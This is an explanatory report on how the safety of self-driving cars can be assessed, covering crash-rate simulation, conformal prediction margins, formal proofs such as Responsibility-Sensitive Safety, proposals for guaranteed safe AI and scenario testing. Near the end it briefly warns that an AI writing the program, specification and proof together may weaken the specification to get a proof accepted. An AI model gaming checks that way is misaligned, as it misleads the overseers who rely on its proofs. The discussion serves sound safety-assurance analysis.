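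*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the tests, a vehicle cut in while errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Plain simulation found no failures. One search method found them very efficiently but tended to find the same pattern repeatedly. In Feng's experiments, one way of training the traffic produced more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate was below the true rate. A high crash count therefore doesn't show that a search has covered everything.

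The Michigan test may have a blind spot of this kind. Because the tested car is a black box, the simulator estimates which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in the car's place. It will concentrate on situations that are hard for people, but software can fail where a person would not, like the robotaxi that tracked only the front half of an articulated bus. To allow for errors in the human model, Liu and colleagues mix natural behaviour into the altered traffic. This keeps such failures possible in the simulation, but they may still be too rare to appear. The formula printed in their paper leaves out the natural behaviour that the text describes, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

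A company can reduce the danger by running several searches that start from different assumptions and comparing the crashes they find. An official can also test the search by running it on a software version that is known to have made a mistake on real roads, such as when Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones or passed stopped school buses. If the company's simulator doesn't find the mistake without a hint, its estimate for the next version probably leaves something out too.

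### The gap between simulated and real traffic

Importance sampling can at best recover the crash rate in the simulation. Liu and colleagues say this could differ from the real crash rate mainly because the simulated sensor data and the simulated people may be unrealistic.

The simulation didn't test the sensors. Autoware received the true position of every object, so the rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles reflects only its decisions. A car that had to find the same objects with cameras and lasers could miss some of them, and its crash rate would probably be higher. A company whose software goes straight from camera images to steering couldn't skip the sensors this way, and would need convincing artificial images for the test.

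The researchers gave each simulated driver a small probability of briefly ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles, to make the driving realistic. They then repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of different human errors and reran the traffic until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. Human drivers in the finished simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. Liu and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the simulation is faithful, but they had tuned it to crash statistics, so the close match mainly shows that the tuning worked. A harder check would be to tune the simulation on one city's crashes and then predict another's. They also had no real data to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

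Simulated drivers could crash into each other as often as real drivers do and still react differently from them when a driverless car stops for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues accept that reproducing human behaviour over long periods remains difficult.

Test tracks close part of the gap between simulation and real driving. When the researchers drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles, it had several kinds of crash, consistent with the simulation. This is evidence that the simulated steering and braking were realistic, but it is little evidence about the traffic, which was still virtual, or the sensors, which the researchers had again bypassed. They also tested a Tesla, using its own sensors, against a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. It passed all ten cases, which covered two situations that Autoware had failed. Even if the ten had been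 a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the Tesla fails fewer than 26% of such cases.

The published figures have also changed between versions of the work. In March 2025, Sun and colleagues estimated Autoware's rate at 4.16 crashes per thousand miles and the human rate at 1.86 per million, a ratio of about 2,200. The ratio in the later papers is about 1,000, and more than half of the difference comes from the change in the human figure. This difference is unimportant for Autoware, but a factor of two could decide whether a car close to the human benchmark passes.

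A crash rate from any of these simulators also covers only the hazards that the simulator includes. Feng and colleagues concentrated on moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and temporary changes to the road for later work. TeraSim can add construction zones and lane closures, but someone still has to decide how often they occur.

The most convincing check would be to compare a simulator's prediction with what happens on the road. Before releasing a new version, a company could publish the number of injury crashes its simulator predicts over the next 50 million miles. At Waymo's present rate there would be about 34, though the count would usually vary by chance between 23 and 46. If the simulator had predicted 17, there would be about a 90% chance that the actual count would show the prediction was too low. Waymo has a large public fleet that can supply such data, but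 Autoware does not.

A successful prediction would apply only to the version the company tested because, as He and colleagues point out, one update can greatly change how the real car differs from its simulated copy. Fast simulation at least makes it practical to repeat the test after each update. The check works for injuries because they are fairly common, but a simulator's estimate of deaths, which are rarer, could be wrong by a factor of two for years before the road record showed the error.

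## Using conformal prediction to bound errors

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a single prediction, and the margin contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. It does less than a simulator, which estimates how often a whole car will crash. Engineers like conformal prediction because it works with any prediction software, including neural networks that nobody can fully analyse. But it needs far too much data to bound very rare harms directly, and its guarantee can fail once the car starts acting on the margins.

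Suppose a car has to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a standard procedure, which would work like this:

1. Train the prediction software on one set of recorded pedestrians.
2. Run it on n other pedestrians and measure each error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
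3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α (alpha), and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The k-th smallest error is the margin.
5. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

With 99 errors and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of being within 1.2 metres of the predicted spot, because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 old and new errors, and it falls inside the margin if it is one of the lowest 90.

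This argument holds even if the software is poor, although the margin will then be wide. It requires exchangeability, the assumption that new and past cases could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution meet this condition, but a hundred errors the software makes on one pedestrian over ten seconds would not, because they resemble each other more than they resemble its error on the next pedestrian.

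### How many cases rare harms require

The rank k can't be higher than n, because the tester has only n errors to choose from. So n must be at least 1/α − 1. With fewer cases, only an infinite margin would keep the guarantee.

| Acceptable miss rate | Minimum number of cases | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | about 300 million |

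The last column is there because the basic guarantee holds on average over all the sets of cases a tester might have collected. With 999 cases and a target of 1 in 1,000, the margin is the largest of the 999 errors. There is a 37% chance (0.999^999) that none of them comes from the worst 0.1% of errors, in which case the margin will be too small. A company normally collects one set and uses the resulting margin in every car, so it would be taking a 37% risk that its true miss rate is above the target.

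To reduce that risk to 5%, the tester solves 0.999^n = 0.05, which gives about 3,000 cases. Failure-free testing requires the same number because the calculation is the same, except that it counts cases without a failure instead of cases inside the margin. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) makes a similar connection to Wilks' tolerance limits, a classical statistical method. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to show that something almost never happens.

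A missed forecast also doesn't always lead to a crash. The forecast may have missed because the pedestrian stopped to look at a phone, and the car will usually make a new forecast a moment later. To turn a miss rate into a crash rate, a company would need evidence from roads or simulators of how often misses lead to crashes.

### When the misses are the dangerous cases

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose 95% of pedestrians walk steadily and 5% run into the road. A margin that misses 2% of the walkers and 62% of the runners misses 5% of pedestrians overall, so it meets a 95% target even though it fails for most of the runners, the people the car is most likely to hit.

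One fix is to calculate a separate margin for each group. The runners then get a wider margin and their own guarantee, but the company needs separate data on them. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would take at least 999 recorded runners, and the company would have to record about 20,000 pedestrians to find that many. The car must also recognise the group in time, and a child about to run may look just like one who is waiting. Using ever smaller groups wouldn't produce a guarantee for every individual situation, which *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as impossible. An official can still ask for the miss rate in each group that matters, such as children or people in the road at night.

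Ordinary conformal prediction also treats all misses alike, whether the pedestrian was ten centimetres outside the margin or three metres. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss with a loss, which can take any value up to some maximum B. For example, the loss might be the share of pedestrians in a camera image that the car's detector overlooks. If λ (lambda) is the detector's sensitivity, the tester chooses the lowest λ at which

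n/(n + 1) × (average loss over n past images) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next image is then at most α. If there are 999 past images, the maximum loss is 1 and α is 1%, the average loss on the past images must be about 0.9% or less. The researchers tried the method on software that marks growths in medical images of the gut, allowing it to miss at most 10% of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the software missed an average of 9.87%.

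Rare harms are again a problem because of the term B/(n + 1). If the loss is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, meeting a target of one in 100 million takes about 100 million cases, even if nobody dies in any of them.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The number of overlooked pedestrians meets this condition, because making a detector more sensitive only adds detections. Total harm may not meet it, since a car that brakes at every shadow will hit fewer pedestrians but be rear-ended more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the true expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target.

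They suggest assigning each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but if extreme caution is itself dangerous, there may be no setting that meets the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result. A company that applies the method to total harm should therefore show which of these approaches it used.

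### Driving by the margins

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used conformal margins to steer a simulated car through a junction with four pedestrians. They recorded 2,600 sets of pedestrian paths and used 1,000 to train a neural network, 1,500 to calculate the margins and 100 to test the car. Twice a second, the car planned its next five seconds to stay outside every margin plus a fixed safety distance.

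A drive is safe only if many forecasts in a row hold. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of any failure over 30 half-second steps. The chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the 30 separate chances, so they divided the 5% equally, which left 1 in 600 for each step. With 1,500 past errors and a miss rate of 1 in 600, each margin was the 1,499th-smallest error, which is the second largest.

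The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of the 100 test runs. That is within the 5% target, though it shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 4.7%. The experiment also departed from the theory. Each run had 60 steps instead of 30, and the researchers calculated margins at many different times and used the smallest for each forecast length. They also let the planner cross a margin if it could not find a plan that satisfied all of them. The result is encouraging evidence that the margins are useful, but it doesn't confirm the guarantee.

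### When pedestrians stop behaving like the recorded ones

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the margin while the system runs. In a typical rule with a 10% target, each miss widens the margin by nine centimetres and each success narrows it by one. The margin settles where about one forecast in ten is a miss, even if pedestrians gradually change how they walk.

This method doesn't require exchangeability, but it guarantees only the long-run share of predictions that miss. A car's margins could be too narrow for nearly everyone in a crowd leaving a stadium, and the guarantee could still hold because the margins were needlessly wide on quiet streets. The method also widens its margins only after misses occur, so the first people to behave in a new way get the old margin.

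In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small simulated robot to cross a 12-metre square among 20 people who made no effort to avoid it. To test it under changed conditions, they then let a fifth of the people move at up to two metres per second, faster than anyone had in training. They trained three copies of each type of robot and ran 1,250 tests.

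| Robot | Runs with a collision, usual crowd | Runs with a collision, some people rushing |
|---|---|---|
| No margins | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Received the margins as information | 5.9% | 23.0% |
| Also learned to limit how far it entered them | 2.9% | 12.8% |

The full method halved the collision rate among rushing people, but the robot still hit somebody in one run out of eight, which is far too often for a real crowd. Most of the improvement came from teaching the robot to respect the margins. Supplying them as information helped only a little. The margins contained the person's true position 90% to 92% of the time, depending on how far ahead the robot was predicting, compared with a target of 90%. Meeting the target for forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how many collisions to expect.

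Margins can also grow too wide for a robot to reach its goal. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated a crowd of eight people. A robot using an older adaptive method reached its goal in only 20% of runs, because the margins often grew so large that no route avoided them all. Their own robot first plans a route that may cross the margins, then checks it against them. If the route fails the check, the robot looks for a slower or stopping manoeuvre that passes. It reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in each of nine settings and collided in at most 10%. However, ten runs per setting are too few to show that collisions are rare.

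Guo and colleagues are unusually open about what their guarantee leaves out. They bound the share of moments when the robot is too close to somebody by adding up four items:

- the target miss rate;
- an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer;
- the share of moments when the robot has lost track of a person nearby;
- the share of moments when no available manoeuvre passes the check.

On a busy street, the last two items could easily be larger than the target miss rate, and conformal prediction does not reduce them. A company that quotes only the first item leaves out much of the risk.

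In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that covers each run, not just the long-run average. Their system observes something about current conditions, such as traffic density, and generates artificial errors to match. It then widens the margin enough to cover any remaining difference up to a stated size. In ten simulated environments, five of them new to the system, these margins met the 90% target and almost completely prevented collisions. The test was mild, with only two moving obstacles whose range of speeds hardly changed. The guarantee also holds only if the stated size is large enough, and the researchers accept that nobody can know whether it is without some prior knowledge of the new conditions.

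### When the car changes what it is predicting

Any guarantee that relies on past errors can fail when people react to the car. Suppose a company records pedestrians while its cars creep through junctions. The prediction errors are small, so the margins are small, and the cars start to drive faster and closer to people. Pedestrians now hesitate or jump back, and the old errors are no longer a guide to the new ones. The old and new cases are not exchangeable, so collecting more data from the slow cars would not help. If the company records new errors and updates the margins, the driving changes again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this "endogenous distribution shift".

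Lindemann and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the car doesn't affect how pedestrians move, which they considered roughly true of a car that drives cautiously. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away as the car came near, and used a forecast that ignored this reaction. The margin was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. When the researchers calculated the margin once and kept it, it contained the path in almost none. When they recalculated it after each round of 1,000 runs, the success rate still fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, and recovered only once the car's driving had settled down. These misses weren't necessarily collisions, since the pedestrian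 was moving away from the car.

Their repair starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and shrinks it gradually. Before each change, it adds an allowance for how much people might react to the new driving. In a second simulation, with drones, the first margin was 8 metres and the measured errors called for only 1.31. The researchers assumed that each metre of change in the margin could shift the other drones' paths by at most 0.6 metres. The next margin therefore had to be 3.82 metres, because

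3.82 = 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82)

After five rounds the margin was about one metre and still met the 90% target. In the pedestrian simulation, the repaired margin settled at about 0.78 metres and met its target throughout, whereas the margin that the researchers never updated was about 0.54 metres.

This solution works if someone knows the limit on people's reactions, which is 0.6 in the example. The researchers could use such a limit because they had written the rules for the simulated pedestrian. A company would have to estimate it for real pedestrians, some of whom will react far more strongly than others, and an estimate that is too low would make the margin too small.

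Yao and colleagues found that a robot's collision rate can depend heavily on how people react to it. A robot trained among people who made way for it collided in 0.9% of runs with such people, but in 49.5% of runs with people who ignored it. A robot trained among people who ignored it collided in 2.9% of runs with such people and 0.1% of runs with people who made way. Training a system among people who don't cooperate is therefore safer, although it doesn't restore the statistical guarantee.

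The most useful question for an official to ask is which version of the software was driving when the company recorded its errors. If an update has since changed how the car approaches people, the company should measure the miss rate again with the new version, starting in a small area or with a safety driver.

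## Proving that a system is safe

Test miles, simulations and conformal margins all rely on samples, so they can miss failures in cases nobody tried. A formal proof covers every case its assumptions allow, tested or not. It links three things:

- a model of the system, which may be its actual code or a simplified description;
- a model of its surroundings, including what other people and objects can do;
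- a specification, such as "the car never hits the vehicle in front".

A proof always concludes that the system meets the specification if the system and its surroundings behave as modelled. Proving a bound on the risk, as He and colleagues recommend, needs the same three parts. A computer can check every step of the reasoning, but not whether the real car's brakes match the model or whether the specification leaves out something people care about.

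### A metro line and a Mars lander

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since 1998. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, which starts from a short mathematical statement of what the software must do, such as keeping trains apart. Engineers then add detail in small steps until they have working code, and prove at each step that the new version still does what the previous one specified.

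A metro's surroundings are unusually easy to model because the trains follow fixed tracks, platform doors keep passengers away from them, and no other traffic uses the tunnel. Even so, the proof covers only the software. If a sensor gives the wrong position for a train, correct software can still issue an unsafe command.

The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 is a similar case. According to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), engineers used a verification tool to show that the software would not fail because of certain bugs in its code. The proof did not cover the parachute, the terrain or the computer's transistors. Historically, about half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of that risk would cut a 50% chance of failure to about 40%, which is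 well worth doing but far from proof that the rover will land safely.

### Checking a neural network

Driving software relies heavily on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules an engineer wrote. Most of the calculation in a simple network is linear, which computers handle easily. Proofs are difficult because of the network's switches, usually ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero.

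Suppose a small neural network takes a number x between −1 and 1, calculates max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and adds them. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each max operation separately. Each can reach 1, so this proves only that the output is at most 2. An exact method splits the problem into cases. The output is x if x is at least 0 and −x if x is negative, so it never exceeds 1. But each max operation can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of these operations can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

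*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that avoids most of this splitting. It first allows the outputs of some switches not to match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a switch into two cases only if the repairs don't produce an answer. It could therefore check networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could handle.

Researchers tried to prove safety properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype used 45 neural networks with 300 switches each. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises that the drone is clear of conflict. A proof of this covers every combination of speeds and distances in a stated range, which no amount of testing could do. But it covers only the network's advice. Showing that the aircraft won't collide would also require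 a model of how they fly and respond to the advice.

Tools have improved a great deal since then, and they now compete every year on shared problems and equal hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition in Lisbon. The best tools can check some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually show only that small changes to one particular image will not change the network's answer.

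That claim is modest partly because nobody knows how to state a stronger one. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, an engineer would need a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian. Bigger computers don't help engineers write that definition. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if we could define correctness so precisely, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". ACAS Xu was well suited to proof because its inputs were already distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could write down what the advice should be.

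Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible prompts ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a tool with access only to inputs and outputs can't verify a property for all of them, and that a practical proof has to cover a narrower set of inputs with a structure it can use.

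Sometimes engineers can replace the network instead. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network trained to add numbers. An automated tool worked out what the network was doing and wrote it as ordinary code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It worked because everyone agrees on what addition is. It is much less clear that a pedestrian detector contains a short program that a tool could extract.

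### Keeping a safe distance

Proofs about a car's driving decisions are easier to write, because they can start from positions and speeds instead of images. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for following other cars, cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aim to prove that a car that obeys the formulas never causes a crash. They don't claim it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it.

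The rule for following another car assumes the worst behaviour that its limits allow. The leader brakes as hard as it can. The follower keeps accelerating until its reaction time is over, then brakes at the lowest rate it guarantees. The gap between them must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed, ρ (rho) is the reaction time, a is the follower's greatest acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking, and B is the leader's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

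Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the follower's braking is 4 and the leader's is 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

The follower travels 10.4 metres while reacting and another 57.8 metres while braking, and the leader takes 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap d is 43.2 metres here. If the gap falls below d, the follower must, after its reaction time, brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each unsafe period begins with just enough room to stop, so the follower never hits the leader, however long they drive.

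If the leader has better tyres and can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap becomes 48.2 metres. A car that keeps a gap of 43.2 metres is still following its programmed rule, and the proof is still valid, but one of the proof's assumptions is false and the car is five metres too close. The table shows what happens at 43.2 metres if the follower otherwise behaves as badly as the rule allows.

| What is different | Gap needed | Speed at impact |
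|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.2 m | no impact |
| Leader brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 48.2 m | 14 mph |
| Follower brakes at 3 instead of 4 | 62.4 m | 24 mph |
| Follower takes 1 second to react, not 0.5 | 62.6 m | 28 mph |
| Leader stops dead, for example by hitting a lorry | 68.2 m | 32 mph |

These are worst cases, and a false assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. If the leader brakes at 10, the follower can still stop in time by braking at 4.4 instead of 4. But the follower then depends on spare braking capacity, which the proof didn't guarantee.

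*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules to cars that hand some of their computing to other machines. Any network delay would add to the car's reaction time, which may make that time harder to guarantee.

### Choosing assumptions for a real road

A company could avoid the problem with the leader's brakes by assuming that the leader can brake without limit. Its car would then have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic couldn't flow normally that way. They want regulators to set reasonable values. That would be sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, and it is easy to overlook that choosing 8 as the braking limit is such a decision.

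No single following distance suits every road, because a gap that is safe on an icy hill would be much longer than necessary on a dry, flat road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many things that change how hard a car can brake. Owners fit better tyres or brakes, and the following car's brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. Downhill slopes also reduce braking, as do bends, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn.

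One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many smaller domains, each with its own limits and proof. A car would use one set of numbers on a dry, level street and another on a wet hill. The remaining risk is that the car misidentifies the conditions it is in, but testers can measure how often it does this, such as by mistaking a wet road for a dry one.

Koopman and colleagues also found a kind of crash that the original formula does not cover. Suppose both cars again travel at 20 metres per second, but this time the follower brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the leader at only 4. The formula gives a required gap of zero because the follower would stop well short of the leader. But at first the follower is still accelerating while the leader slows down, and it gains 2.4 metres before its stronger braking takes effect. A follower one metre behind would therefore hit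 the leader, which the formula does not account for because it compares only the cars' final positions.

The original proof assumed that the follower's brakes were weaker than the leader's, but didn't list this as a condition of the rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) later proved the rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling moving objects, and stated the condition at the start. This is a good argument for checking proofs by machine, since the checker rejects any step that depends on an unstated assumption, though it doesn't check whether the stated assumptions are true.

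Strauss and Mitsch also produced monitors, small programs that compare the real cars' movements with the model. The proof applies as long as the two agree. If the leader brakes at 10, the monitor can report that the proof no longer applies, and the car can brake harder than the rule requires. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose automatically reopening the safety claim whenever a monitor detects a broken assumption. Both ideas are useful, but a warning that arrives after the leader starts braking may come too late.

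The rule also assumes that the distance to the car in front is known. To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose separate sensing systems that check each other, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a claim of at most 10^-9 deaths per hour. If the systems fail independently, two that each fail in one hour out of 30,000 would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli showed that independence is as hard to test as the whole system, and heavy rain or low sun could easily affect two sensors at once. The guarantee for the complete car is therefore much weaker than the proof that its following distance is safe.

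### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to much more capable systems. Developers would supply a quantitative safety guarantee made of three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, and others can check the proof.

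RSS is a small example of the same scheme, since its world model covers two cars and its specification is one sentence. The proposal grades each part by how much confidence it deserves. The grades for world models range from having no model, through a trained network that nobody can read, to a model that experts can inspect and tie to known physics. A trained model is the easiest to obtain. However, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that a model's safety can't be inferred from its accuracy alone, because other errors, such as those in memory or planning, can also lead to unsafe decisions.

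Dickson's main objection is that a proof covers symbols, not the world. He argues that to prove a machine that makes DNA to order can't produce anything harmful, somebody would have to model what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of the science. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

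Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can cover a single task and treat what it leaves out as uncertainty, so that the result is an upper limit on the chance of harm. The specification can forbid particular outcomes instead of capturing everything people value. A commenter on Dickson's essay makes the same point about DNA, arguing that it is far easier to prove that a machine can't make certain listed pathogens than to prove that it can't make anything harmful.

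This reply is right, but it accepts a much weaker guarantee. The narrow proof would be valuable, and engineers could probably write it, because it compares one sequence of letters with a list of others. But it would not stop someone from making a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Similarly, the precise answer from the simulated cut-ins and stopped lorries left out a whole kind of crash. A list of forbidden outcomes may cover most of the danger from an AI with a single job, but it will cover much less of the danger from one that can do almost anything a person can do at a computer.

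Harm to others is especially hard to specify. In the discussion of Dickson's essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark, argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety is provable. Another commenter agrees that a program can come with a proof of how it will behave. But suppose the program sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and triggers an unknown bug. To forbid that, the specification would need to describe every way every other computer could break. Omohundro answers that he has the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware won't leak its secret keys. That goal is much more believable, and it requires proofs about the systems around the AI rather than about everything the AI might do.

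Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden change to its circuits. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because an online user can't see which model is answering. Inspections can address some of this, as they do for cars and aircraft, but then the guarantee also depends on the inspectors.

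*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can confirm every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. This more theoretical objection carries less weight, because an official doesn't need a verifier that can confirm every compliant case. If a verifier can't confirm that one design is safe, the company can submit a simpler one, as Omohundro recommends.

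### What changed when AI learned to write the proofs

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was a strong practical argument against relying on them. Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates". By late 2026, AI had gone well past that level. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the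 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Writing a long computer-checked proof no longer needs a large team of people. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Mathematicians could trust the result without reading all 17 million lines. They had to trust the checker, which is a fairly small program, and agree that the last line really stated the Riemann hypothesis. That statement fits in a sentence, and mathematicians had agreed on it for more than a century. The proof also didn't need a model of the physical world. A proof about a driverless car has to model physical details such as worn brakes, and there is no short, long-agreed statement of what it should prove. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving far more than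 with modelling and specification, and so far the best evidence is all about proving.

Making proofs easier to write still helps with safety, perhaps most of all with software updates. A changed program needs a new proof, and if an AI can write one overnight, a company can prove the same properties again for every release. Accumulating failure-free miles again would take longer. Easier proofs also make it practical to divide a domain into hundreds of small ones, each with its own limits, as Koopman and colleagues suggested. An AI could also send each plan with a proof that it obeys a given rule, so that a simple checker could reject any plan whose proof fails, without anyone having to trust the AI.

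AI can help with specifications too, though less directly. Engineers can ask it to search for behaviour that a specification permits but nobody wants, such as the collision that the original RSS formula missed. It can also translate written requirements into logic. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that earlier attempts to do this with language models had limited accuracy, and they use fixed templates instead. Newer models will probably do better, but even a perfect translation would keep any gaps in the original requirements, and people will disagree about what those requirements should include.

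The world model still has to be checked by measurement. Suppose a company assumes that no more than one emergency stop in a million is harder than 8 m/s². By the 3 / r rule, it needs about three million recorded emergency stops, none above that limit, to support this with 95% confidence. The statistics are the same as for failure-free miles, and no proof can avoid them. But if a proof reduces the question of whether a car will hit the one in front to a few facts about brakes, tyres and reaction times, testers can check those facts long before they could measure the death rate, because hard braking happens every day and deaths are rare.

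Now that proofs take little effort to produce, a company can also present an impressive number of them that provide very little evidence of safety. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space can be proved to obey the following-distance rule. If a proof's assumptions contradict each other, a checker will accept any conclusion drawn from them, including that the car is safe. An AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof together may weaken the specification because that is the easiest way to produce a proof the checker will accept.

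Someone independent of the company should write or review the specification and assumptions behind a proof. The people who judge the evidence should spend their time on these, which are short enough to read, and can also test the specification against past incidents. If it would have allowed a robotaxi to pass a stopped school bus or drive into a closed construction zone, it needs another rule.

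## Testing against a catalogue of scenarios

A scenario is a described situation in which testers try out a system, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. A past incident can also be made into a scenario. Companies collect thousands of scenarios in a catalogue and test each new version of their software against them. Testing against a good catalogue will show if a car handles a known danger badly, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the car will crash, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

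### From a sentence to a test

The international standard for this kind of testing is ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2022), which applies to motorways and similar roads. Its steps are:

1. Decide what the tests should show.
2. Define the range of situations that matter.
3. Identify the factors that make those situations dangerous.
4. Choose test scenarios that cover the range.
5. Give each scenario exact values and assign it to a simulator, a test track or a road.
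6. Run the tests.
7. Judge the results as a whole.

For the first step, one of the standard's examples is that the car should prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. This requires no target crash rate, but someone has to define "competent and careful".

Testers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) credits these levels to PEGASUS, a German project on automated motorway driving. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower vehicle cuts in". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, so testers can repeat it exactly.

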